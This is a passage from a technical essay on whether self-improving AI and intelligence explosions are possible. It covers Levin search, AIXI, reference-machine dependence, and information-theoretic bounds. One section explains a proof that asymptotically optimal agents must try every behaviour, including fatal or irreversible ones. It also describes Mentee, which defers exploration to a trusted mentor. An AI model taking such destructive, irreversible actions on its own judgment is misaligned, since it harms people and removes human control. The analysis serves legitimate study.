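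So Levin search could reach a seed of at most about 400 bits, or 50 characters, and a seed that needs 10^20 steps would have to fit into about 41 characters. Schmidhuber's experiments used a small programming language with 73 instructions. If all of them are equally likely, each takes about 6.2 bits, so such a seed could have at most about 54 instructions. The inclusion argument gives no reason to think that a self-improving AI can be that short, though nobody has proved that it can't.

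There are two obvious ways to shorten the seed. One is to choose a programming language in which the whole seed is a single instruction. But then the designer of the language has already written the self-improver, which is unnecessary according to step 5. The other is to look for a short program that produces intelligence by simulating a world in which it evolves. Schmidhuber points out that if our universe is computable, a scheme like SIMPLE also computes its entire history, with a constant slowdown. The program for that history, which includes every scientist and every invention, might be short, but it would be extremely slow. Lloyd's 10^120 is the most the universe can have computed, and a simulation of the whole universe would require at least that much. The search would multiply it by 2^l. A much smaller simulated world might be enough, though nobody knows how small it could be.

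### Keeping the list of proved programs

Hutter's M avoids the factor 2^l(p), but it covers only self-improvers with the required proofs, and the largest part of its running time is usually c_p, the time needed to find the proof. With the unspecified multiplier in c_p set to 1, the machine with 10^18 operations a second could find proofs of up to 66 bits in a year. All the operations in Lloyd's estimate would be enough to find proofs of up to about 375 bits, or 47 characters. A formal proof that a useful program is correct and fast would normally be much longer.

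M also incurs this cost on every instance, unless process A continues its proof search from one instance to the next, as in the version mentioned earlier. For N instances x₁, …, x_N, the two limits on the total time are

- N · c_p + the sum of 5·t_p(x_i) + d_p·time_tp(x_i), if M starts afresh each time;
- c_p + the same sum, if M keeps its list.

In the earlier example with n = 1,000, c_p was about 10^36 steps and the other terms came to about 10^10. For 1,000 such instances, the first limit is about 10^39 steps. The second is about 10^36, and all but about 10^13 of those steps are for the proof search.

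The difference is even greater if M finishes each instance before it has found the proof. Suppose it solves every instance in 5 × 10^12 steps with the program it started from. Process A gets a tenth of these steps, but it needs about 2.5 × 10^34 to reach the 100-bit proof. Process C shuts down process A when it prints the answer, so an M that starts afresh on each instance loses A's work and never finds the faster program. An M that keeps its place in the search finds it after about 5 × 10^22 instances, which is far too many to be useful, but it solves large instances faster from then on.

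The version with a lasting list is a simple self-improver, because it uses what it found while solving earlier problems to solve later ones faster, without anyone changing its code. Its self-improvement is not yet recursive, because process A always goes through the proofs in the same order and at the same speed. Each extra bit of proof length doubles the work, and nothing on the list makes the next proof easier to find. A designer could change that by letting M replace its own proof search. Schmidhuber (2011) mentions in *POWERPLAY* that his self-rewriting Gödel machine can start as Hutter's algorithm and later replace it with something faster.

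A defender of the inclusion argument can treat the whole series of instances as one long problem. Hutter describes a version of M for continuous streams of input in which process A keeps running, so the time for finding the proof counts only once per stream. AIXItl also searches for proofs only once, when it is set up, and keeps the programs it finds. This is a legitimate way to state the theorem, but in practice the solver avoids repeating the search by retaining what it has found, which is the kind of improvement that was supposed to be unnecessary.

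### What is possible in principle

The best defence is to accept all these numbers and say that the theorem was meant to show what is possible in principle, not to describe a machine someone could build. Schmidhuber defends AIXI in a similar way in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He calls the approach practically infeasible but thinks it provides a mathematically sound theory of AI and a yardstick for later work.

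This defence does rescue statement 4. For problems with a fast verifier and no outside information, Levin search is a fixed program that solves everything a self-improver solves, with running time of the same order of growth as the self-improver's total time. The ability to rewrite its own code therefore does not let a program solve problems that no fixed program can, or make its running time grow more slowly than that of every fixed program. This holds for seeds of any length, including those too long for any physical computer to find by search.

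Step 5 is different because whether someone needs a self-improver depends on what they want to do and how much time they have. If it were enough that M would eventually find an algorithm, nobody would need Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, SEARCH, or any other clever algorithm that universal search already contains. Schmidhuber notes in the POWERPLAY paper that most real problems are so small that the constant slowdowns can make universal solvers infeasible.

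Step 5 also misdescribes what happens inside the search. When Levin search gets its answer from the seed, the seed has improved itself along the way, and the guarantee for Levin search is as good as it is because of those improvements. The theorem shows that people don't need to know which program is the seed if they accept a slowdown by a factor of 2^l(seed). It does not show that the answer would have come as quickly without self-improvement. It also gives no reason to think that self-improvement is impossible, because the argument assumes that the seed succeeds in improving itself. That stronger conclusion needs a different argument, such as Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction.

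## The arguments that an intelligence explosion is impossible

An intelligence explosion is impossible only if no amount of self-improvement can take a system far beyond the human level. One argument for this starts from AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score on a formal scale of intelligence. Another starts from a limit on how much information a program can add to itself. Yampolskiy uses neither, and argues by contradiction that a program can never write a successor more capable than itself. Much of the mathematics behind these arguments is correct, but the errors usually come in applying it to real machines.

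### A maximally intelligent agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to machines, humans and even dogs. They treat an agent as something that interacts with an environment in turns. It takes an action, and it gets back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment ν, with later rewards usually counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the form that Leike and Hutter (2015) use in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the Legg-Hutter measure Υ (upsilon) is

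Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν.

K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a fixed reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, just as each extra bit of length halves a program's share of time in Levin search. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. The environments include one that always gives the full reward and one that never gives any, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

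AIXI's initial beliefs about which environment it is in use the same weights. It revises these beliefs as observations come in and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that AIXI's highest score is unsurprising, because the definition of Υ uses the same mixture of environments that AIXI maximises expected reward over.

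In his 2012 paper, Hutter wrote that the existence of such an agent would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible. The argument goes like this:

1. Υ measures intelligence.
2. No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI.
3. So intelligence has an upper limit.
4. So intelligence cannot explode.

Hutter illustrates the idea with games. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, perfect strategies are easy to learn. Nobody can play more intelligently than that, so even an unlimited increase in speed would not cause an intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search all possible moves to the end of every game. That search is far too long to carry out, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

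Hutter also shows that an upper limit on intelligence can disappear when the scale changes. Suppose perfect chess counts as an intelligence of I = 1, and a program's intelligence at time t is t. The program reaches the limit at t = 1 without an explosion. If we instead score the same program by 1/(1 − I), its score is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5, and he doubts that the infinite score would correspond to a real explosion.

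The second scale can still be more useful. If I is the fraction of tasks that a system completes without a serious mistake, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks per mistake. A rise in I from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of 0.009, but it means ten times as many tasks per mistake, which an airline would care about. So the fact that a scale has an upper limit does not determine how much improvements near that limit are worth.

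Even on the original scale, statement 4 does not follow from statement 3. An upper limit on intelligence rules out an intelligence singularity, but an explosion only has to go far beyond the human level. The limit prevents that only if humans are already close to it.

### How far below the limit humans are

Hutter suggested that humans may already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals, because behaviour that people called irrational has often turned out to make sense for a different goal. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he wrote. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he knew of no good argument that the series should end near humans. He expected that much more intelligent machines were possible, but left open whether their arrival would deserve to be called an explosion.

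He also suggested that tiny differences in Υ could have large effects. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage might decide who survives or gains power, as a split second decides a race. He called this analogy weak, but the definition of Υ gives a better reason to take tiny differences seriously. An environment can add no more than its weight to the score. If the shortest program for an environment has 500 bits, an agent that earns the full reward there instead of nothing gains at most 3 × 10^-151. That agent would normally do better in many similar environments too, so its total gain could be larger, but an enormous difference in ability in our world could still be a negligible difference in Υ.

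The limit is also a limit on average performance across environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents do better on Earth than AIXI would, because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it. Google's self-driving system, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI, even though it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. In any one environment, the best possible policy sets the limit, and AIXI may be well below it.

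Hutter and Legg returned to the subject in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report with 14 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind. It treats AIXI as the end point of a continuum, with human-level AI much further down and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in between. By its standard, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

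Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. Unlike brains, AI systems can run faster on faster computers, be copied along with everything they have learned, and pool experience with their copies. The researchers expect diminishing returns, or limits on the growth of computing power, to determine how far AI gets. They also list limits that apply to any intelligence, such as the speed of light, the time experiments take, and problems no algorithm can solve, but add that it is hard to infer from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

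This is a judgement about the advantages of computers, and nobody has calculated how far humans are below AIXI. But two of the people who developed the idea of the ceiling now use it to describe how much room there is above the human level.

A process of self-improvement could also stop well before it reaches the ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises discussions that assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence. A system may run out of improvements once it uses its resources as well as possible, or its growing size and complexity may hinder further improvement. The speed of improvement may also have an upper limit. Any of these could prevent an explosion, but the existence of AIXI implies none of them, so each would need its own evidence.

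Hutter discusses one such lower ceiling by imagining a virtual society of software minds that runs on a fixed amount of computing power. The society could have inventions, fashions and sudden collapses, but he finds an intelligence explosion there implausible, "even with algorithmic improvements". If extra computing power only adds minds, without speeding up any of them, he expects each mind's intelligence to stay limited. The intelligence of the society as a whole might still explode, though he notes that it is not obvious how far an ant colony's intelligence would grow with its size.

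Hutter does not derive this view from a theorem. Fixed hardware does have a performance ceiling, because a computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs and one of them must be the best, but we don't know how high that ceiling is. Programs on the same hardware can differ in speed by astronomical factors, as Levin search and the programs it runs do, so better software may still bring large gains on a fixed computer.

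### The choice of reference machine

All of this assumes that Υ ranks agents in a definite order. The order depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure the complexity of environments. For Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine matters little in theory. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed interpreter, so changing the machine changes the complexity of every object by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no similar guarantee limits the effect of this choice on AIXI.

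Their main construction works as follows:

1. Pick any computable policy π, however foolish, such as doing nothing.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it gets no reward from then on. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Choose a small number ε. Give the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2. The result is still a legitimate set of weights for AIXI.

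An AIXI agent with these weights assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to departing from π leading to hell. As long as it follows π, the new environment and the usual mixture produce the same observations, so this probability doesn't change. With ε = 0.01, the probability is about 99 per cent, and departing from π can be worth at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

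Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI will stick to π and be right a third of the time, while an agent that guesses at random would be right half the time.

The rigged reference machine can be close to an ordinary one. With ε = 1/1,024, it needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In Levin search, a 10-bit difference between programming languages slows some programs by a factor of up to 1,024 without changing how their running time grows, but a difference of that size can determine whether AIXI ever tries anything new.

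Three results about Υ follow:

- With the wrong reference machine, AIXI's score on an ordinary version of Υ can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If AIXI stays the same and someone rigs Υ instead, AIXI's score can be close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. The rigged measure gives almost all the weight to an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some version of Υ puts it as close to the top as anyone likes.

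Pareto optimality does not help either. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is, because whenever two policies differ, some environment rewards the first for its choice and punishes the second.

Υ has a maximum whichever reference machine is used, so statement 3 still holds. But the distance between humans and that maximum depends on the machine. If human behaviour is computable, one version of Υ puts humans almost at the top. Another version puts them almost at the bottom, because the trick of punishing an agent's first action works against humans as well as against AIXI. This undermines any attempt to use Υ to show that humans are close to the limit or far from it. The case that they are far from it has to rest on other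 evidence, such as the comparison with dogs or the advantages of software.

A defender of Υ can reply that rigged machines are unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a good criterion for a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to train on as much data as possible from interesting sources.

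Υ also ignores how much time and memory a program uses, as Leike and Hutter's proof that programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score shows. If each reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before, a program that copies AIXI's first 44 actions gets within 1 per cent of AIXI's score, whatever it does afterwards. It can do this with a table of AIXI's choices. Even if each turn has only two possible outcomes, the table needs about 18 trillion entries, and nobody knows how to fill them in, but neither problem lowers the program's score. Υ is therefore a poor guide to what a self-improving machine could gain, since much of the gain could come from doing the same things with less time and memory.

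### How much a program can add to itself

The information argument concerns a program that improves itself without outside help. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked the SL4 mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out agents that change at random and leave the selection to an outside test, as well as agents that receive outside information on how to improve.

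Matt Mahoney later gave his own definitions, which Yampolskiy summarises:

- A goal G is a function that gives every output a score. The outputs are numbers.
- P(t) is the output of program P when it gets the number t as input and has t steps to finish. If it does not finish, the output counts as 0. P has the goal G if, from some point on, its score never falls as t grows and always rises again later.
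- Program Q improves on P if both have the goal G and, roughly, Q scores higher in the same time.
- An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which improves on the one before. P₁ is a recursive self-improver if every program in the series prints the next one when it gets the special input −1.

Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program in such a series is at most O(log n). The reason is simple. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can produce P_n by asking each program for its successor until the nth appears. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so

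K(P_n) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms.

A million rounds of self-improvement add about 20 bits, and a trillion rounds add about 40. Yampolskiy concludes that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

In a message that McCabe (2008) quoted in the same SL4 discussion, Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample to a stronger claim sometimes made in this debate, that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity at all. His machine copies itself and raises a model number, n, by one in each copy. It has infinitely many distinct descendants, but only finitely many programs are at most as complex as the first machine, so some of the descendants must be more complex. The increase comes from the length of the model number, about log₂ n bits, so the example is consistent with Mahoney's bound.

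The millionth copy is also no more capable than the first, so complexity can rise without any gain in ability. Ability can also rise with little gain in complexity. Suppose the goal is to output large numbers, and program P_k multiplies its input t by k and prints P_(k+1) on request. For large enough t, the millionth program scores a million times as high as the first, with about 20 more bits of complexity. Nobody would call this intelligence, but it at least roughly fits Mahoney's definitions. He announced his own self-improving program in the thread *A model of RSI* (2008) and called it "rather trivial". A critic answered that the rewriting was only an illusion, because program and data do not differ in substance.

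A precomputed table is a more useful example. Suppose a program needs 10^12 steps to solve each of 1,000 problems, and each solution is 1,000 bits long. The program solves them all in 10^15 steps, then writes a successor that contains the answers. The successor is a million bits longer but, like the chess endgame table, hardly more complex than the program that generates it. If looking up an answer takes 1,000 steps, the successor is a billion times faster on these problems. Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this speedup because it ignores how long the shortest program runs. Levin's measure Kt, which counts running time, would add about 50 bits for the 10^15 steps needed to compute the table.

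Yudkowsky discussed the argument in the 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that a closed system without true randomness cannot become more complex, except for the few bits needed to specify how long it has been running. He imagined a simulated tournament of 10^44 evolving organisms, roughly one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. The winner may have an intricate body and brain, but it is no more complex than the program that specifies the tournament.

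He then imagined a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. By the mathematical definition, the civilisation contains 400 bits of complexity. The human who wrote the program is far more complex, since specifying one particular brain takes much more than 400 bits, but the civilisation would be vastly more capable. A person who swallowed "a bucket of random bits", as Yudkowsky puts it, would become more complex but no better at mathematics.

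The argument draws on a real limit, which is that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If a solver gets this right for all programs up to some size, that size can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a small constant. Some people infer that a system has to become more complex to solve more problems. Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur, because high complexity is necessary for solving all problems up to a large size but does not guarantee it. Most programs fall far short of the limit that their complexity sets, so they could improve a lot without becoming more complex. He concedes that a self-improving mind without sensory input could not get past the level of his imaginary civilisation, but that ceiling gives little reason to doubt an explosion.

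The argument also applies only to closed systems, and practically every AI system receives data. If a system reads D bits while it improves, the limit becomes

K(P_n) ≤ K(P₁) + D + log₂ n + smaller terms.

A video feed of a million bits a second delivers about 86 billion bits in a day. Most of them are useless for self-improvement, but the total is far more than the 40 bits that a closed system gains in a trillion rounds. Mahoney's bound depends on his assumption that the system receives no outside information, so it does not apply to a system that runs experiments or reads about computer science.

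Yudkowsky argues that with unlimited computing power, a mind could learn as much mathematics from a simulated universe as from the real one, so its senses would mainly help it find out which universe it is in and where. A real machine has limited computing power, so outside data can also help it with mathematics. For example, if someone gives it a solution that would have taken 2^40 trials to find, it only has to check it.

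A newer version of the argument concerns language models that train on their own output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a result by Hector Zenil, who argues that such training cannot improve a model without bound unless the model keeps receiving outside signals or the system also builds symbolic models. The survey concludes that recursive self-improvement and unbounded self-improvement are different claims, and that internal revision supports only the first. Open-ended improvement would need continued access to data, computing power or an environment, or some ingredient that current systems lack. This is a useful warning about closed training loops, but it does not establish how far a bounded process could go. Most plans for self-improving AI also include some contact with the world, if only by running code to see whether it works.

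### Writing a solver and being able to solve

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, an online reply to a later version of the information argument, restates the argument's basic idea without the technical vocabulary. The idea is that a machine gains nothing by building another machine, because it could already simulate any machine it can build. The reply objects that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

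Yampolskiy's proof has the same structure. He introduces it as an attempt to prove formally that intentional recursive self-improvement is impossible:

1. Let R₁ be a program that cannot solve some difficult problem x.
2. Suppose R₁ changes its own code and becomes R₂, which can solve x.
3. The change could have been part of R₁'s process of solving x, so R₁ could solve x after all.
4. This contradicts statement 1, so R₁ cannot make any such change.

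"Can solve" might mean "solves eventually, however long it takes." The proof then works if R₁ gets no outside information and its ability to rewrite itself counts as one of its ways of solving problems. But it shows only that self-improvement does not enlarge the set of problems that a program eventually solves. Levin search already includes every self-improver in this sense, and that did not make self-improvement useless or impossible.

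If "can solve" means solving within a deadline, statement 3 is false. Let W be the time R₁ needs to write R₂, let s be the time R₂ needs to solve x, and let B be the time available for each problem. R₁ fails and R₂ succeeds whenever

s ≤ B < W + s,

provided that R₁'s old method also takes longer than B. Suppose the old method takes ten hours, the rewrite takes 100 hours, the new method takes one minute, and the deadline is one hour. R₁ misses the deadline whether it uses the old method or rewrites itself first. Once the rewrite is finished, R₂ meets the deadline every time. A thousand such problems would take 10,000 hours with the old method and about 117 hours with the new one, including the time for the rewrite. Nothing here is contradictory, because R₁ could not meet the deadline at the start and R₂ can meet it at the end.

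Mahoney's definitions, which Yampolskiy restates in the same paper, separate the two abilities. A program pursues its goal on input t and prints its successor on input −1. P₁ can therefore print P₂ and still score lower than P₂ in the same time. The multiplying program above is a simple example of Mahoney's improving sequences, which could not exist if Yampolskiy's proof held for abilities with a time limit.

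Yampolskiy also argues informally that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent". Yudkowsky had mocked this kind of reasoning with the remark that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Programmers can write a chess program that beats them. In principle, they could play just as well by working through its instructions with pencil and paper, but at one instruction a second, a move that requires a billion instructions would take them about 32 years.

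The proof has a further gap if R₁ learns something between the start and the rewrite. Suppose R₁ lacks a fact it needs to solve x, finds it in a book, and stores it in R₂. Statement 1 was true of R₁ before it read the book. To close this gap, Yampolskiy would have to count everything R₁ might ever read as part of what it can already do, and then "cannot solve" would no longer describe the program as it is now.

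He offers two other supporting considerations. One is that intelligence may be a resource like energy, so a machine could not create more of it, just as it could not run forever without fuel. But physicists have a conservation law for energy, and he cites no such law for intelligence. The other is a group of results about re-optimisation, which means solving a problem given the solution to a smaller version of it. Complexity theorists have proved that, for some problems, this is as hard as starting from scratch. But "as hard" here refers to complexity classes, which ignore constant factors, so the earlier solution may still save a lot of time.

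## Problems to which the optimality theorems do not apply

The arguments so far assume that universal search can solve the tasks an AI faces. The theorems cover a task only if a computer can verify an answer, either by checking it directly or by proving that the program that produced it is correct. Many of the tasks people want an AI to perform do not meet this requirement.

### Where the conditions fail

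Levin search needs a fast verifier. It can find an assignment that makes a logical formula true, but it cannot decide whether one exists, because if none does, no candidate passes the check and the search never stops. Hutter lists this decision problem among those that do not fit Levin's form. His algorithm M can solve it, because a program that tries all 2^n assignments of the formula's n variables completely specifies the right answer.

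M needs that specification, and for many problems nobody can write one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives four examples, each harder to specify than the last. For the shortest route through a set of towns, a program can compute the length of any proposed route. For the cheapest way to build a car, engineers often have a reasonably accurate model of the costs. For a molecule that tastes as much as possible like strawberry, the necessary physical model may not exist or may be too hard to solve. For a painting that a particular person will like, the only evidence is that person's judgment of each painting, and nobody can turn that into a program without scanning the person's brain. M therefore has no specification to use in the last case, and the person would have to judge every candidate that Levin search produced.

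A missing time bound is a less serious problem. Many programs for the travelling-salesman problem provably reach the right answer, but nobody has a good, easily computed bound on their running time. M can use the actual running time as the bound instead, but its guarantee then multiplies that time by the large constant d_p. For a 1,000-bit program, the step counter must contain the program, so it is also about 1,000 bits long. That makes d_p about 5 × 10^603, while the factor for Levin search is about 10^301.

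Some answers also depend on facts that the machine does not have. Suppose a safe has 2^20 possible codes and locks permanently after three wrong attempts. A machine with no information about the code has about a 3 in a million chance of opening it, however fast it computes. By contrast, reading a message encrypted with RSA requires finding the two prime factors of a public number. This may take impractically long, but the number determines its factors, and the machine can check them by multiplying.

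Schmidhuber argues that search is less general than learning from rewards, because search need not involve predicting unseen data. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, which extends Levin's result to language models, assumes a verifier throughout and calls this restriction "admittedly narrow". It notes that most real problems also require learning from data, and its theory leaves out tasks in which the system has to learn what counts as success.

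### When one test takes a whole life

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In the lifelong version, the environment never resets. A program's value is the total reward it brings over the agent's entire life, so the only direct way to test it is to run it until that life ends. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) concludes that universal search is not applicable here, let alone optimal, because it could test only one program and "afterwards life would be over".

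The objection is weaker when an agent can repeat the task. A chess program can lose a thousand games and start the next one from the same position, so each game is a separate test, and losing one does fairly little harm. An accurate simulator also helps, since an agent can try out a thousand simulated lifetimes before its real one. But building an accurate simulator again requires facts about the world.

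*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a robot that has neither advantage. It works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops and never receives another reward, because it has had no chance to learn to recharge. The paper concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs built-in abilities to keep it running, much as animals rely on reflexes and children rely on their parents.

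### What AIXItl's optimality covers

A general agent therefore has to choose between behaviours that it cannot test. AIXItl, which Schmidhuber writes as AIXI(t,l), uses proofs to choose. Before each action, it runs every program of up to l bits that provably never overestimates its own future reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Each program gets t steps, and its estimate counts as zero if it does not finish. The agent searches for the proofs before it starts acting, by checking all strings of L bits, where L is a third limit that its designer chooses.

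Schmidhuber gives the setup time as O(L · 2^L). Hutter's own figure is O(L² · 2^L), because checking a proof takes on the order of L² steps. For L = 1,000 the two differ by a factor of 1,000, which is negligible compared with 2^1000. Each turn takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, or about 10^36 when l = 100 and t = 1,000,000. The setup then takes about as long as 10^271 turns.

Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the three limits, where one program is at least as good as another if its estimate of future reward is at least as high after every possible history. The estimates are lower limits on the reward that AIXI's mixture of all computable environments predicts. The theorem therefore compares the rewards that programs can justify predicting from that mixture, not the rewards they would collect in the actual world. A program that acts very well but cannot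 justify a high estimate ranks low. Hutter doubts that a program could act well in complicated cases entirely without good reasons, but concedes that it might need unreasonably long to turn those reasons into a provable estimate.

AIXItl thus avoids the objection that one test takes a whole life, because it can reject behaviours without carrying them out. But its guarantee is much weaker than Levin's. The correctness of an answer from Levin search doesn't depend on prior beliefs, whereas AIXItl's choices are only as good as its initial weights. The theorem would not help the robot with the flat battery unless those weights already implied that running out of power was dangerous.

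### Agents that try everything

Researchers have also looked for agents that do well in every computable environment, whatever their initial weights. They call such agents asymptotically optimal, a term that refers here to reward but in Levin's and Hutter's theorems to running time. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1, its expected future reward approaches the highest that any policy could achieve from the same position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more.

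Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this standard is dangerous. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that keeps reward close to the maximum for ever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes each conceivable event or loses the ability to cause it. One such event is the agent's own destruction, and they call the agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause that event.

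The proof rests on a lemma that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose that a situation keeps recurring, and that the agent tries some computable behaviour in it only n times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until someone tries the behaviour for the (n + 1)th time. After that, every reward is the maximum.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments.
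4. In the second environment it passes up the maximum reward again and again, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the definition.

The agent must therefore try every computable behaviour infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If some behaviour destroys it with probability ε each time, its chance of surviving m separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000. The assumption about heaven matters in step 4, because an agent that already receives almost the maximum reward loses almost nothing by passing up a better world. Cohen and colleagues add that, for the agents people have actually designed to be asymptotically optimal, the result holds even without this assumption. The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker, namely that either the event happens or the opportunities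 for it stop occurring with any regular frequency.

The theorem gives no bound on how soon any of this happens, and an agent could live for a very long time first. A sceptic could also object that an agent is safe if nothing can destroy it. Cohen and colleagues answer that this is true of a chess program but not of a person or an autopilot, which could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities. Their answer is plausible for agents with bodies, but it relies on ordinary experience, not on the proof.

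AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so it can stop exploring and avoid actions that might be fatal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always earns 0.5 and a risky one that earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to that step never coming, and each reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before. Trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the step never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action. If the risky action in fact starts earning 1 at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent avoids that loss by never giving up on the risky action,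 even if it might be fatal.

For agents that can suffer permanent harm, asymptotic optimality is a poor standard because it requires too much exploration and too little success. It compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human, whom its designers trust not to do anything disastrous. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

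Levin search tries every candidate program, but it runs them inside a computer, where a bad one only wastes time. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can always return to the state it was in before a mistake. An AI that acts in the world may make mistakes that do more than waste time and that it cannot undo.

### Is AI design a search problem?

Designing a better AI might still belong to the class that the theorems cover, since most of the work takes place inside computers. Part of it clearly does belong. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and a proof can show that a new routine computes the same products in fewer steps. Matrix multiplication is also Hutter's main example of a problem for M, so the argument that only a constant factor remains applies to this part of AI design as far as the theorem supports it. However, a faster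 routine produces the same AI in less computing time. To get a more capable AI, somebody still has to use the saved time for something else, such as training a larger model.

Other changes, such as a new network structure, a different learning rule or another selection of training data, alter what the system learns. Researchers know of no proof that such a change will improve the model, so they train a model with the change and measure its performance.

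A training run followed by a test is itself a computation, so it can serve as the verifier. However, the running time in Levin's bound includes the time for checking, so the factor 2^l also multiplies the time of the training run. For a change that takes 20 bits to describe and five minutes to test, the bound is about ten years on one machine. For a 40-bit change with the same testing time, it is about ten million years.

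Levin search is also guaranteed to run within a constant factor of a rival's time only if the rival checks its answers in the same way. A designer who can predict an experiment's result from theory, or from a few earlier experiments, can skip most of the checks. If checks take longer and longer as models grow but predictions do not, the designer's advantage eventually exceeds any constant factor.

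### Noisy experiments

Two training runs with the same recipe normally give different scores, because the computer sets the model's starting values and the order of the data at random. Researchers control this randomness with a number called the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed and found that the resulting variance was roughly twice the sampling variance, which is what the usual error bars show. It had been comparing recipes as if each would always get the same score. *SERA* (2026) reports that the typical improvement in research on coding agents is 1 to 3 per cent, while the median standard deviation between seeds in its own experiments was 1.2 per cent.

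Levin search stops at the first candidate that passes, so a verifier that sometimes passes bad candidates can make it return one. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on how to pay people for advances in open challenges, cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged training code, that one single-seed check would credit about one in seven useless changes. If 10 of 1,000 candidate changes really help and all 10 pass, about 141 of the 990 useless ones also pass, so roughly 93 per cent of the accepted changes are useless.

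More runs reduce the problem. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to noisy tests by repeating each test until the average is clear enough. If single results have a standard deviation of σ and the candidate's true average is a distance m from the pass mark, the number of runs is about

n ≥ z²σ²/m²,

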